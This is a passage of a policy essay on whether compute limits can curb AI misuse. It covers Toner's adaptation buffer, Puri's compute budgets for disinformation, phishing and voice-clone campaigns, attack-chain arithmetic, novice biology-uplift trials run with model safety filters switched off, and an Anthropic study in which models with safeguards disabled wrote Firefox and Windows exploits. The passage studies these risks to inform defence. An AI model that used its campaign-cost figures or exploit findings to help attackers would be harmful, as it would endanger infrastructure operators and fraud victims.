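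Preventing terrorism means controlling access to a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Once one model reaches that level, the cost of building others that can do the same falls. Toner compares this with an imaginary world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on AI would become more invasive and less effective in the same way. She considers chip export controls useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

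She proposes to use the delay instead. The period she calls an adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when it becomes widely available. Governments can lengthen it by forecasting capabilities earlier or by slowing the release of open equivalents. In 2025 she judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were on the verge of giving such help.

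Many of the measures Toner suggests for this period don't involve AI. For biological threats, they include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. For cyberattacks, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best models into widely used defensive software and planning for recovery after a major attack. She presents these as sketches by a non-specialist. Some of them would reduce the damage from an attack whichever model the attacker used and however cheap it became.

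Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Vaccines and infrastructure take years, while the table's fastest rate gives under two years for $S = 100$. A new technique could also make models that are already public much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. Several new threats could arrive together. She still prefers to work on adaptation. She says that many people who call for nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two, which she also supports.

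The same falling costs can support a more alarming conclusion. If the cost of training falls threefold a year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost $1 million in 6.3 years. Many more companies could then build a dangerous model, and a thief would need to break into only the least protected one. Nobody could recall the stolen copies. On this reading, the delay ends with the first successful theft, which may come well before the people who misuse the model could afford to train one themselves. And if a capability favours attackers so strongly that no defence can catch up, governments would have to use the delay to set up lasting controls, despite Toner's objections to them.

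Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, take a position between these two. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread after a short "critical period", during which they want leading companies to warn governments and supply defensive tools. If a capability heavily favours attackers, they also want governments to restrict access to compute to delay the capability's spread substantially.

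Cutting an offender's compute to a tenth adds a fixed period to the wait, as shown above, while slowing the spread of efficient new models reduces $k$ and so multiplies the wait. If $k$ fell from 10 to 3, the wait for $S = 100$ would rise from 2.0 years to 4.2.

### Whether a lasting lead is as good as a cap

An objection to the whole argument is that offenders may eventually get every capability and still do little harm. If defenders always have a better model, they can fix each weakness before offenders can exploit it. Toner gives the example of using a GPT-6-level model to defend against attacks by a GPT-5-level one. Every capability would still spread after a delay, but the defenders' lead would cap harm for as long as it lasted.

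Toner thinks this can work in some cases and treats it as one part of adaptation. Let $L$ be the time by which attackers' models trail defenders' models, and $d$ the time defenders need to turn a finding by their best model into protection that people have installed. The lead protects defenders only if $d$ is smaller than $L$. Suppose $L$ is twelve months. A browser company that ships a fix within a month is safe against the weaknesses its model can find. A water company that replaces its control software every five years is exposed for four of them, even though the best model found the flaw before attackers could.

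Even a quick response may not be enough in fields where attack is easier than defence. In an example from Pilz and colleagues, a very capable model for predicting how proteins behave may still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. A lead in capability then doesn't protect people. Even if the model does find a cure, the new medicine still has to be tested and manufactured.

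The lead can also lose its value when models approach a performance ceiling, beyond which further improvement makes no practical difference. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a developer with a hundred times the compute gains almost nothing over a rival on that task. If offenders need only a fixed level of skill, and that level is near the ceiling, they will eventually have models as capable as the defenders' models.

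Diminishing returns have a similar effect even before models reach any ceiling. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models the gap in prediction error between the best model and one that a user can run on a fixed budget. Suppose, for illustration, that every hundredfold increase in effective compute halves a model's error rate, and that the defender always has a hundred times the attacker's effective compute. If the defender's model makes errors on 8 per cent of tasks, the attacker's makes them on 16 per cent. After efficiency gains multiply both sides' effective compute by ten thousand, the rates are 2 and 4 per cent. The defender still has a hundred times as much effective compute, but the gap in error rates has shrunk from eight percentage points to two.

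A small gap may still decide a direct contest. Pilz and colleagues give the example of financial trading, where a tiny advantage in speed is enough to win. They add that defenders near a ceiling can use their larger stock of chips to run more copies than the attackers. A cap on scale favours the defenders here, because they can check a great many systems while an offender with one server can attack only a few at a time. This advantage helps less against attackers who need only one success. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of a hundred attempts gets through.

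The size of the lead also depends on the opponent. Pilz and colleagues expect it to be largest against individuals and smallest against authoritarian states or irresponsible companies that can train models close to the frontier. Defenders may also be unable to make full use of their lead. A company with the best model may see no profit in defending a hospital's network, and may need legal permission to enter it. Protecting people from manipulation might mean reading their private messages. If developers can't reliably control their most capable models, they may have to defend with weaker ones, which would shrink their lead.

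## The case that most misuse needs too little compute to be limited

Compute limits delay misuse only if the offender is short of compute, and some analysts argue that for most common misuse offenders are not. Consumer hardware is enough to write fraudulent emails, clone a voice or post propaganda. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) uses the term "Big Compute" for the opposite assumption, that dangerous models run on large clusters that officials can track, and lists small models among the developments that challenge it.

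In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of RAND, an American policy research institute, offers the most detailed evidence for this view. He counts a model as low-compute if it has fewer than 30 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, its weights take up less than 15 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. He measures how fast models are shrinking, estimates the compute that several harmful campaigns would need, and compares the results with ordinary business and academic work.

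### Smaller models for the same score

Puri downloaded the records of more than 5,000 open models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. He scored each model by its average on six benchmarks, including tests of reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that beat a given score and found the 25th percentile of their sizes, the point below which a quarter of them fell. He did this for five scores between 30 and 50 per cent, when the best model on the leaderboard scored 52 per cent.

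The size fell over time at every level, including about tenfold in a year for a score of 35 per cent. That year probably ended around May 2025, the access date given in the paper's references.

One weakness of this measure is that it depends on which models people upload. Suppose one model with 7 billion parameters and nine with 70 billion beat the score. The 25th percentile is 70 billion. If users upload nine more variants of the small model, it falls tenfold to 7 billion, although nobody has learned to make a better small model.

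However, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, found a similar rate with a method that avoids this problem. They fitted a curve that relates a model's size to its score, using a series of reference models. For any other model, the curve gives the size $\hat{N}$ that a reference model would need to match its score $S$. They divide this by the model's real size $N$ to get its capability density:

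$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}(S)}{N}$$

Among 29 open models, the highest capability per parameter doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a twelvefold increase in a year. For example, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024 matched or beat a 7-billion-parameter model from the previous September. Xiao and colleagues caution that the rate depends on the benchmarks and reference models.

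These rates are much faster than the threefold annual gain that Gundlach and colleagues estimated from prices. If models shrink tenfold a year, one with Kimi K2's benchmark scores would fit on a top laptop after about 11 months instead of 1.9 years. Epoch AI estimated a similar lag. It found that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier, but warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer because small open models are more often tuned to benchmarks.

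### The compute budget of a campaign

A disinformation campaign could consist of a thousand posts or a million, so Puri based the size of each simulated campaign on real events.

| Campaign | Real case | What the models generate | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | Automated accounts posting about Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 short posts | 15 to 30 days |
| Spear-phishing (fraudulent emails to chosen people) | A 2015 fraud against the network equipment maker Ubiquiti | 2,500 to 25,000 texts and two images | 15 to 30 days |
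| Voice cloning | Telephone scams reported in 2023 | Spoken replies in a live conversation | 1 to 2 seconds per reply |
| Sexual deepfakes | DeepNude, an app released in 2019 | About 100,000 images | One to three months |

He split each campaign into separate tasks of generating text, images or speech. To find the cost of each task, he ran small open models on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017, and used a profiling program to count the calculations and the memory traffic. He then added up the tasks and divided by the time available, which gives the speed the attacker's hardware must reach:

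$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_j p(x_j)$$

Here $T$ is the time available and $p(x_j)$ is the compute needed to generate item $j$ with settings $x_j$, such as the size of the model and the length of the text. Nobody knows which settings an attacker would choose, so Puri drew them at random from plausible ranges many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. He kept the middle 95 per cent of the results. Then he multiplied the upper bounds by ten to allow for extra work, such as researching each victim, and divided the lower bounds by ten to allow for more efficient software.

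For every campaign, a single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra desktop chip could supply the computing power for much of the estimated range. Ten V100s would provide more than the upper bound for any campaign. According to Puri, someone could buy such a cluster on eBay for a few thousand dollars, and neither chip was subject to American export controls.

A rough calculation for the disinformation campaign supports this result. At the top of Puri's ranges, a 30-billion-parameter model writes 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 600,000 trillion operations. A V100 can perform about 15 trillion a second, so it would need 11 hours at full speed. If it wrote one post at a time, fetching the weights from memory would be the slower step and would take nearly eight days, which is still within the campaign's schedule.

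Puri's comparison covers a chip's speed but not its memory. At the two bytes per parameter he used, a 30-billion-parameter model takes up 60 gigabytes, while a V100 has 16 or 32. The attacker would have to compress the model or use several chips, and ten V100s have enough memory.

The tenfold allowance for extra work may also be too small if agents research each victim at length. But even if every post took a hundred times as many tokens, ten V100s would finish in under five days at full speed, or in about six weeks at a tenth of that speed.

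Slow hardware is a bigger obstacle to live voice calls, because the attacker can't make up for it by waiting. At the top of Puri's ranges, a 30-token reply within one second requires the chips to fetch 1,800 gigabytes of weights, about twice what one V100 can fetch in that time. A 7-billion-parameter model needs only 420 gigabytes for the same reply. Attackers can therefore still make live calls on limited hardware, but with a smaller choice of models.

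### The overlap with ordinary work

A government could respond by lowering the amount of compute that people may use without a licence or a check. To see how that would affect legitimate users, Puri estimated the compute needed for five legitimate tasks. The table compares these estimates with totals for the two text-based campaigns. Those totals come from multiplying his ranges together, without the tenfold margins.

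| Task | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing calls at a 20-seat call centre for 8 hours | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a 1,000-person organisation's email for 8 hours | 100 to 1,000 |
| **Spear-phishing campaign** | 1,000 to 750,000 |
| **Disinformation campaign** | 10,000 to 600,000 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for 4 hours | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
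| Training a recommendation engine once | 1,000,000 to 10,000,000 |

Puri writes that each of the five legitimate tasks needs more compute than any of the campaigns, but the figures clearly support this only for the recommendation engine. The call centre and the email screening need less than the disinformation campaign. The email figure is probably too low, since 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each make ten million tokens, not the 800,000 that Puri lists. Correcting this raises the compute for email screening to about 10,000 trillion operations, which is still only the bottom of the disinformation range.

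His policy conclusion doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because a threshold fails as soon as harmful and legitimate work overlap. A limit of 1,000,000 trillion operations would stop the recommendation engine but neither campaign. Lowering it to 100,000 trillion would also stop the protein research but still allow smaller versions of both campaigns. A limit of 10,000 trillion would stop the disinformation campaign and nearly all the self-driving work, but not a small phishing campaign.

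Existing thresholds are far above this level. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model counts as a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token, a 30-billion-parameter model would have to train on about 55 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Puri notes that all the models he considered fall below it.

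He accepts that limits on compute can still reduce harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones. For other harms, he suggests testing models of any size for dangerous abilities, building defensive AI, adding filters and watermarks, and preparing the public. He also lists weaknesses of these measures. For example, a filter may be unable to tell a phone scam script from an honest telemarketer's.

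Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, also doubts that anyone can stop people from generating such material. Even if hosted services watermarked all their output, an offender could use an open model that doesn't. Rescorla therefore recommends addressing the effects, for example with digital signatures that show where a genuine recording came from and better ways to verify a caller's identity. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, sees more value in hardware controls, which can buy time, but concludes that they may not contain dangerous capabilities permanently.

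### When one success is enough

Small budgets can also matter for much more serious harm. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made this argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), when small models were less capable than they are now. They estimated that training the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million. Running it cost about $4 an hour for two rented chips, or between 0.2 and 6 cents per 750-word prompt. At that hourly rate, $1.7 million would pay for about 48 years of running the model.

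Seger and colleagues accept that running a model at very large scale takes a lot of compute, but they doubt that serious misuse always requires that scale. In some areas, "only a few inferences" may be enough. For example, someone might need to find just one critical vulnerability to disrupt a piece of infrastructure. This person may need very little compute, unlike the actor in Ord's objection to the cap, who uses a lot of it on one hard problem.

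The amount of compute needed depends on how many attempts fail before one succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the offender needs $1/p$ attempts on average. At the 2023 prices, a success would cost an average of $2 to $60 if the chance per attempt is one in a thousand, and $2,000 to $60,000 if it is one in a million. If the model can't do the task, $p$ is zero and no number of attempts will help. The calculation assumes that each attempt takes one prompt, but an AI agent attacking a network may need a great many prompts for a single attempt.

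Fraud fits the argument better, because one convincing call can pay for a lot of computing. Rescorla describes a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after scammers used a deepfake of her daughter, and a Swiss businessman who transferred several million francs to someone using a clone of his partner's voice. At $4 an hour, $15,000 would rent the two chips for more than five months. Reports like these leave out failed calls, but a fraudster could afford thousands of them before the cost of computing mattered.

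### Whether small models are good enough

The low budgets matter only if a small model can carry out the misuse. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved this for models under 30 billion parameters, but he argues that if they aren't good enough yet, they probably soon will be, given how fast they are improving. For any campaign that small models can't yet carry out, his argument is then that compute limits only delay misuse.

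The evidence is strongest for campaigns that use images, because DeepNude used a small model and people downloaded it over 95,000 times in its first week, in 2019. Puri also cites tests in which people correctly identified images or audio from small models only about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For political messages, he cites Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), who found that models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models.

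Puri's evidence on phishing is less direct. In the study he cites, Claude 3.5, a hosted model, wrote phishing emails as persuasive as those by human experts. He points out that several open models of under 32 billion parameters have overtaken Claude 3.5 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. But those users judge general conversation, so a high rank doesn't show that a model can write persuasive phishing emails.

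Benchmarks may also fail to show how much factual knowledge small models lack. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 facts, many of them obscure, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it must store them in its weights. If the number of facts stored per parameter had grown as fast as the "Densing Law" predicts, accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, the estimated rise was 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li concludes that developers can fit reasoning and other skills into ever smaller models, but that storing more facts still takes more parameters.

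This probably makes little difference to campaigns that need fluent text and few rare facts. It could matter more for misuse that depends on specialist knowledge, where a small model would have to look up facts that a large one has memorized. Direct tests of harmful ability would be better evidence than general benchmarks, but they are scarce. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all the evaluation standards they propose, and most met none.

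### Generating content and reaching people

Puri's simulation measures what it takes to produce messages, not what it takes to get anyone to read or believe them. The Brexit campaign used 13,000 accounts to send about 65,000 posts, or five per account. A language model can write the posts in hours, but someone still has to create the accounts and keep the platform from closing them. In the phishing simulation, Puri assumes the attacker already has access to the company email accounts that send the messages.

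The number of posts also doesn't measure how many voters saw them or changed their minds. This weakens Puri's argument that a modest campaign can do great harm, which uses the example of the Brexit campaign, described as "thought to have influenced" a major political event. In persuasion experiments, participants read the message because researchers show it to them, but people on a social network may scroll past it.

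The 2015 fraud against Ubiquiti is the clearest sign that something other than writing was the obstacle. The company lost over $46 million after attackers impersonated employees and asked colleagues to transfer money. A language model could now write those emails very cheaply, but the attackers succeeded years before any model could write a convincing one.

Generative AI may still have increased the number of such attacks. Puri cites a report by SlashNext, which sells protection against phishing, that phishing rose 1,265 per cent between October 2022 and September 2023. ChatGPT appeared during that period, but the timing alone can't show how much of the rise AI caused. Puri notes that reports of attacks rarely name the model involved, so there is no count of offenders who use small models on their own machines.

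## The case that the real limits lie outside the computer

The thieves who defrauded Ubiquiti needed an employee with authority over payments to believe their emails, a bank to send the money, and accounts to receive it. Faster chips would not have helped with any of this. Some analysts think most serious misuse has similar requirements. A hacker needs a target with an unrepaired weakness, and someone who wants a biological weapon needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. If the lack of one of these stops an offender, a shortage of compute neither caps nor delays the harm, because the offender would fail even with unlimited chips.

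### The arithmetic of an attack chain

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe phishing as an attack chain, a sequence of steps that must all succeed. The attacker scans social media, picks out people who have posted personal details, writes to them, and uses the passwords they give away. A model asked to write one persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud, so Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training models to refuse will ever stop much misuse. They want the main defences further along the chain, in email filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training. These defences, like many of Toner's measures, work whichever model the attacker used.

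An invented example shows what happens when AI improves only one link. A first-time author wants to get a walking guide into bookshops.

| Step | Days | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Walk and check the routes | 40 | 90% |
| Write the text | 20 | 50% |
| Draw the maps | 15 | 80% |
| Print the books | 10 | 90% |
| Persuade a bookshop chain to stock it | 15 | 10% |
| All five | 100 | 3.2% |

Suppose software makes the writing a hundred times faster. Twenty days become a fifth of a day, and the whole project still takes 80.2 days. If a step takes up a share $s$ of the total time and becomes $a$ times faster, the new total is this fraction of the old one:

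$$1 - s + \frac{s}{a}$$

Even instant writing would save only the 20 per cent of the time that writing used to take.

The chances multiply, because every step has to succeed:

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_5 \le \min(p_i)$$

If the software also made the writing certain to succeed, the author's overall chance would double, from 3.2 to 6.5 per cent. If all of the first four steps were certain, it would reach 10 per cent and stop there, because the bookshop chain still turns down nine authors in ten. The least likely step sets the ceiling. (Formal attack-chain assessments, which a later section describes, replace invented figures like these with estimates for real steps.)

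The ceiling holds only if the author gets one try at the hardest step. An author who can approach 20 chains, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of agreeing, has an 88 per cent chance that at least one agrees, and an overall chance of success of 28 per cent. Offenders also differ in how many tries they get. A fraudster whose email fails can easily send another. Someone who raises suspicion while trying to buy a restricted material may be visited by the police and get no second try. Outside limits are therefore strongest where a failed attempt uses up something scarce or exposes the offender.

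Even if each offender's chance of success stays low, the total number of successes can also rise. If AI persuades ten times as many people to try, and each has the same small chance, ten times as many will succeed on average.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, used a chain of this kind to ask who is most likely to carry out a biological attack. In their model, an attacker must complete every step, more powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each one, and weak actors far outnumber powerful ones. They found that when there are many steps, the most likely attacker is still a powerful actor, but that as the number of steps falls, a weak actor quickly becomes more likely.

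Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that there are a thousand weak actors for every powerful one, and that a weak actor has a 30 per cent chance of passing each step and a powerful one 90 per cent. With ten steps, the expected number of successes is about 59 times higher for the powerful actor than for all thousand weak ones together. With five steps, it is about four times higher for the weak ones. A tool that removes whole steps is therefore much more worrying than one that makes a step faster, and the main question about AI in biology is whether it removes steps.

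### Enriched uranium and AI

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan ask which step in the process a government could police, and they compare AI with nuclear weapons. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. The effort was at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical material that is hard to do without. They see no equivalent for AI, because the core techniques are widely known and rivals, especially states, can match the best models within months.

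Chips are also physical, which is why Sastry and colleagues consider them easier to control than software. Kapoor and Narayanan don't object to export controls on chips, which they call a modest intervention that may help a country keep its lead. But they doubt that these controls can keep a dangerous capability from the public when open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Toner takes much the same view of export controls.

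A biological attack has physical bottlenecks beyond the hardware that runs an AI model. Kapoor and Narayanan list materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. They want governments to screen orders to synthetic biology companies, track access to dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these checks. In 2025 they wrote that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about such weapons was already online and the same restrictions on materials work whether an attacker learns from AI or the internet.

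That last claim goes too far, because the same defences may work but may have to be stronger. If better advice doubles the chance that an offender gets as far as ordering materials, the share of dangerous orders that screening misses has to fall by half to keep the overall risk the same.

The essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view that AI will change the economy slowly but not their view of its dangers. They concede that a company has to redesign its work and satisfy regulators before it gains much from a new model, whereas an attacker can skip both steps. These delays therefore give no protection against misuse. The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from each new capability.

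### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on hands-on laboratory skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together simulated building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Nobody received a protocol, and the staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

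Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to be meaningful.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. On the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8 per cent of the group with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, and they finished about six days sooner. The group with models also got further on average, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI models, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models may therefore have somewhat lowered a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

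Small gains on each task could in principle multiply along the chain. A factor of 1.42 on each of three independent tasks would make a person 2.9 times as likely to finish all three. The pooled model gave a factor of only 1.32 for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. People who do well at one laboratory task probably do well at the next, so the tasks are not independent.

So few people finished that the trial was too small to answer the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group to complete the sequence. At the completion rate they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only about 36 per cent of the time. A null result from such a trial rules out a very large effect, but the trial could miss a smaller effect that would still be worrying.

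Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, reflected on it in a piece published by METR (2026). He writes that the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and that several lowered their estimates of the risk. But the trial covered only novices. Nobody has run a comparable trial of whether AI helps trained teams do something new, and he expects that to be much harder to organise. The novice trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. He would like a trial like it every six months.

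The trial was easier in some ways than an offender's task would be. The organisers had already bought the materials and set up the laboratory, two of the outside limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on most. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. The success of five people with only the internet therefore doesn't show that one novice in fifteen could build a virus. Even with this help, novices found the work harder than expected. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group would finish, almost twice the share that did. Only the easiest core task went better than Hong and colleagues had assumed.

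### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The trial's implications for the future depend on why people failed. Better models might change little if people lacked manual skill, but they could remove the obstacle if the problem was bad advice from the models.

At first the results seemed to show that skill was the limit. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because movements are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI models grew less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them grew more convinced that they were missing out.

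Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, came to a different conclusion in November. Their team, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that participants with AI models asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. Part of what looked like a limit outside the computer was therefore a weakness of mid-2025 software. It is still unknown how much of the limit better advice will remove, because scoring a model's answers doesn't show how well a novice can follow them.

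AI models help novices much more in tests done entirely on screen. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could. The gap between a factor of about four on screen and about 1.4 at the bench is the strongest evidence that something in the laboratory still holds people back.

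Findings from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, are less reassuring. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, published in December 2025, models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. AISI's internal studies had also found that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with help from a model. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that plans written by models have proved feasible in a real laboratory, and that the best systems are up to 90 per cent better than human experts at helping with problems that arise there. These findings undercut the idea that laboratory skill is a fixed barrier. But novices' success with a model doesn't show how much the model helped, since some of the novices in Hong's study also succeeded without one.

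No comparable randomised trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November 2026, but there are newer tests of the models themselves. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8 per cent of the criteria, which Reilly and colleagues based on the laboratory's actual decisions. Agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely picked the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that they had the knowledge. The test comes from a company, Gamow Labs. A sensible choice that differed from the laboratory's would lose marks.

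Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a similar pattern among trained scientists. A 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. One reason may be that real experiments fail and give confusing results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a set of 100 routine tasks built on raw laboratory data, because earlier tests used the tidy charts and images that scientists select for publication. If developers now train models to handle raw data, this weakness may shrink too.

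### The bottleneck that moved

In computer security, one limit outside the computer no longer holds. When a software company repairs a flaw, it publishes the repair, and attackers can compare the old version with the new one to find the flaw. They can then attack any machine that hasn't installed the update. Security specialists call such a flaw an N-day, because it has been public for some number of days. Turning a repair into a working attack used to take rare expertise and a lot of time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's repair, and in an analysis of 25 flaws from 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more.

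In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this work Anthropic's models could do alone. All the researchers work at Anthropic, which sells the models. They switched off the safeguards and gave the models 18 recent patches to the Firefox browser and 21 to the core of Windows. Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model they tested, wrote eight working exploits (programs that use a flaw to take control) for Firefox in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. It wrote another eight for Windows without the source code, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the shortage of expertise has "largely fallen away".

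Timing makes this more serious than the saving in labour suggests. Suppose writing an exploit takes 30 days and the rest of an attack takes five. If AI cuts the writing to half a day, the total drops from 35 days to 5.5, or by 84 per cent. The walking guide gained only 20 per cent from a similar speed-up, because writing was a small share of the work. The faster attack also arrives before the repair does. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a repair to 90 per cent of an organisation's devices, and 11 to make them restart. An attacker who needed 35 days would have found most of those devices repaired.

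The study covers only one step of an attack, as Xiao and colleagues point out. An attacker also has to find vulnerable machines, get the exploit onto them and avoid detection. The Firefox tests used the browser's JavaScript engine on its own rather than the complete browser. The Windows exploits gave full control to someone who could already run programs on the machine, so an attacker would need another way in first. Results also varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic sold to the public, produced two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows.

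Xiao and colleagues write that the binding constraint is now a few thousand dollars and access to a model. That is true of writing the exploit, but one of the steps they left out may be the constraint on the whole attack. If those steps are easy, the constraint is the model itself and compute matters again, though a little would be enough. Each attempt on Firefox had a budget of three million tokens, which a single stream at 50 tokens a second would produce in under 17 hours. The memory rule would still apply to a private copy, but the attacker would not need a large fleet.

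Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that defenders have survived this kind of change before. Free programs that search automatically for flaws have outperformed people for years, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders know their own systems better. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. Some defenders are already adapting. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, now releases small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly. A hospital can't do the same with a scanner that its staff may update only on fixed maintenance days. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public bodies to face real risk.

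### Which outside steps could get shorter

The remaining steps of a cyberattack, which the study by Xiao and colleagues does not cover, are mostly computer work. Software can scan for vulnerable machines, deliver an exploit and change its behaviour to avoid detection, so better models could shorten these steps too. The longest-lasting limits are probably on the defender's side, such as a network that restricts what an intruder can reach or backups that remove the need to pay a ransom.

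Fraud faces a firmer limit because the money has to be sent somewhere. AI can help a thief persuade a victim or recruit someone to receive the payment. But it can't make a bank release a held transfer, and a call to a known number will expose a cloned voice, however much compute was used to produce it. Such checks delay honest customers, so banks don't hold every payment.

In biology, AI can help most with planning, interpreting results and finding out what went wrong. An offender could also reduce the manual work by paying a contractor or an automated laboratory to do it. Steps that used to need skill would then need only money and a believable story. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, this kind of change lets weak actors overtake powerful ones. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not hold once developers connect AI models to tools that automate laboratory work, which the study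 didn't test.

But outsourcing also adds risk for the offender, because every contractor is another party who can ask questions, refuse the order or call the authorities. A failure that would have stayed private may now lead to arrest. Whether outsourcing makes the attack easier depends on how well contractors check their customers, which governments can influence directly. Obtaining materials also depends on such checks. A model can't supply materials by giving advice, but it might help someone avoid suspicion when ordering them. It might equally help a supplier recognise a dangerous order, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to improve this kind of screening.

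These limits therefore need upkeep. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that building resilience (the ability to withstand harm and recover from it) limits freedom less than restricting models does, but they admit that it needs money and cooperation from far more people. They think this is why American governments have neglected it. When they looked in 2026 for federal action to coordinate work on cyber risks, they found only a letter from members of Congress recommending such action.

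## Where the views part and how analysts test them

A government with enough money for only chip controls or stricter screening of DNA orders would want to know which is more likely to stop an attack. The four views point to different choices, largely because they rest on different answers to three factual questions.

### Three factual questions

One question is how much compute a damaging act needs. The examples so far range from a handful of prompts to surveillance that would occupy more than a million chips. Another question is whether attackers can use hardware they don't own. An attacker who can't buy a server may still rent one, hijack one or get a hosted model to do the work.

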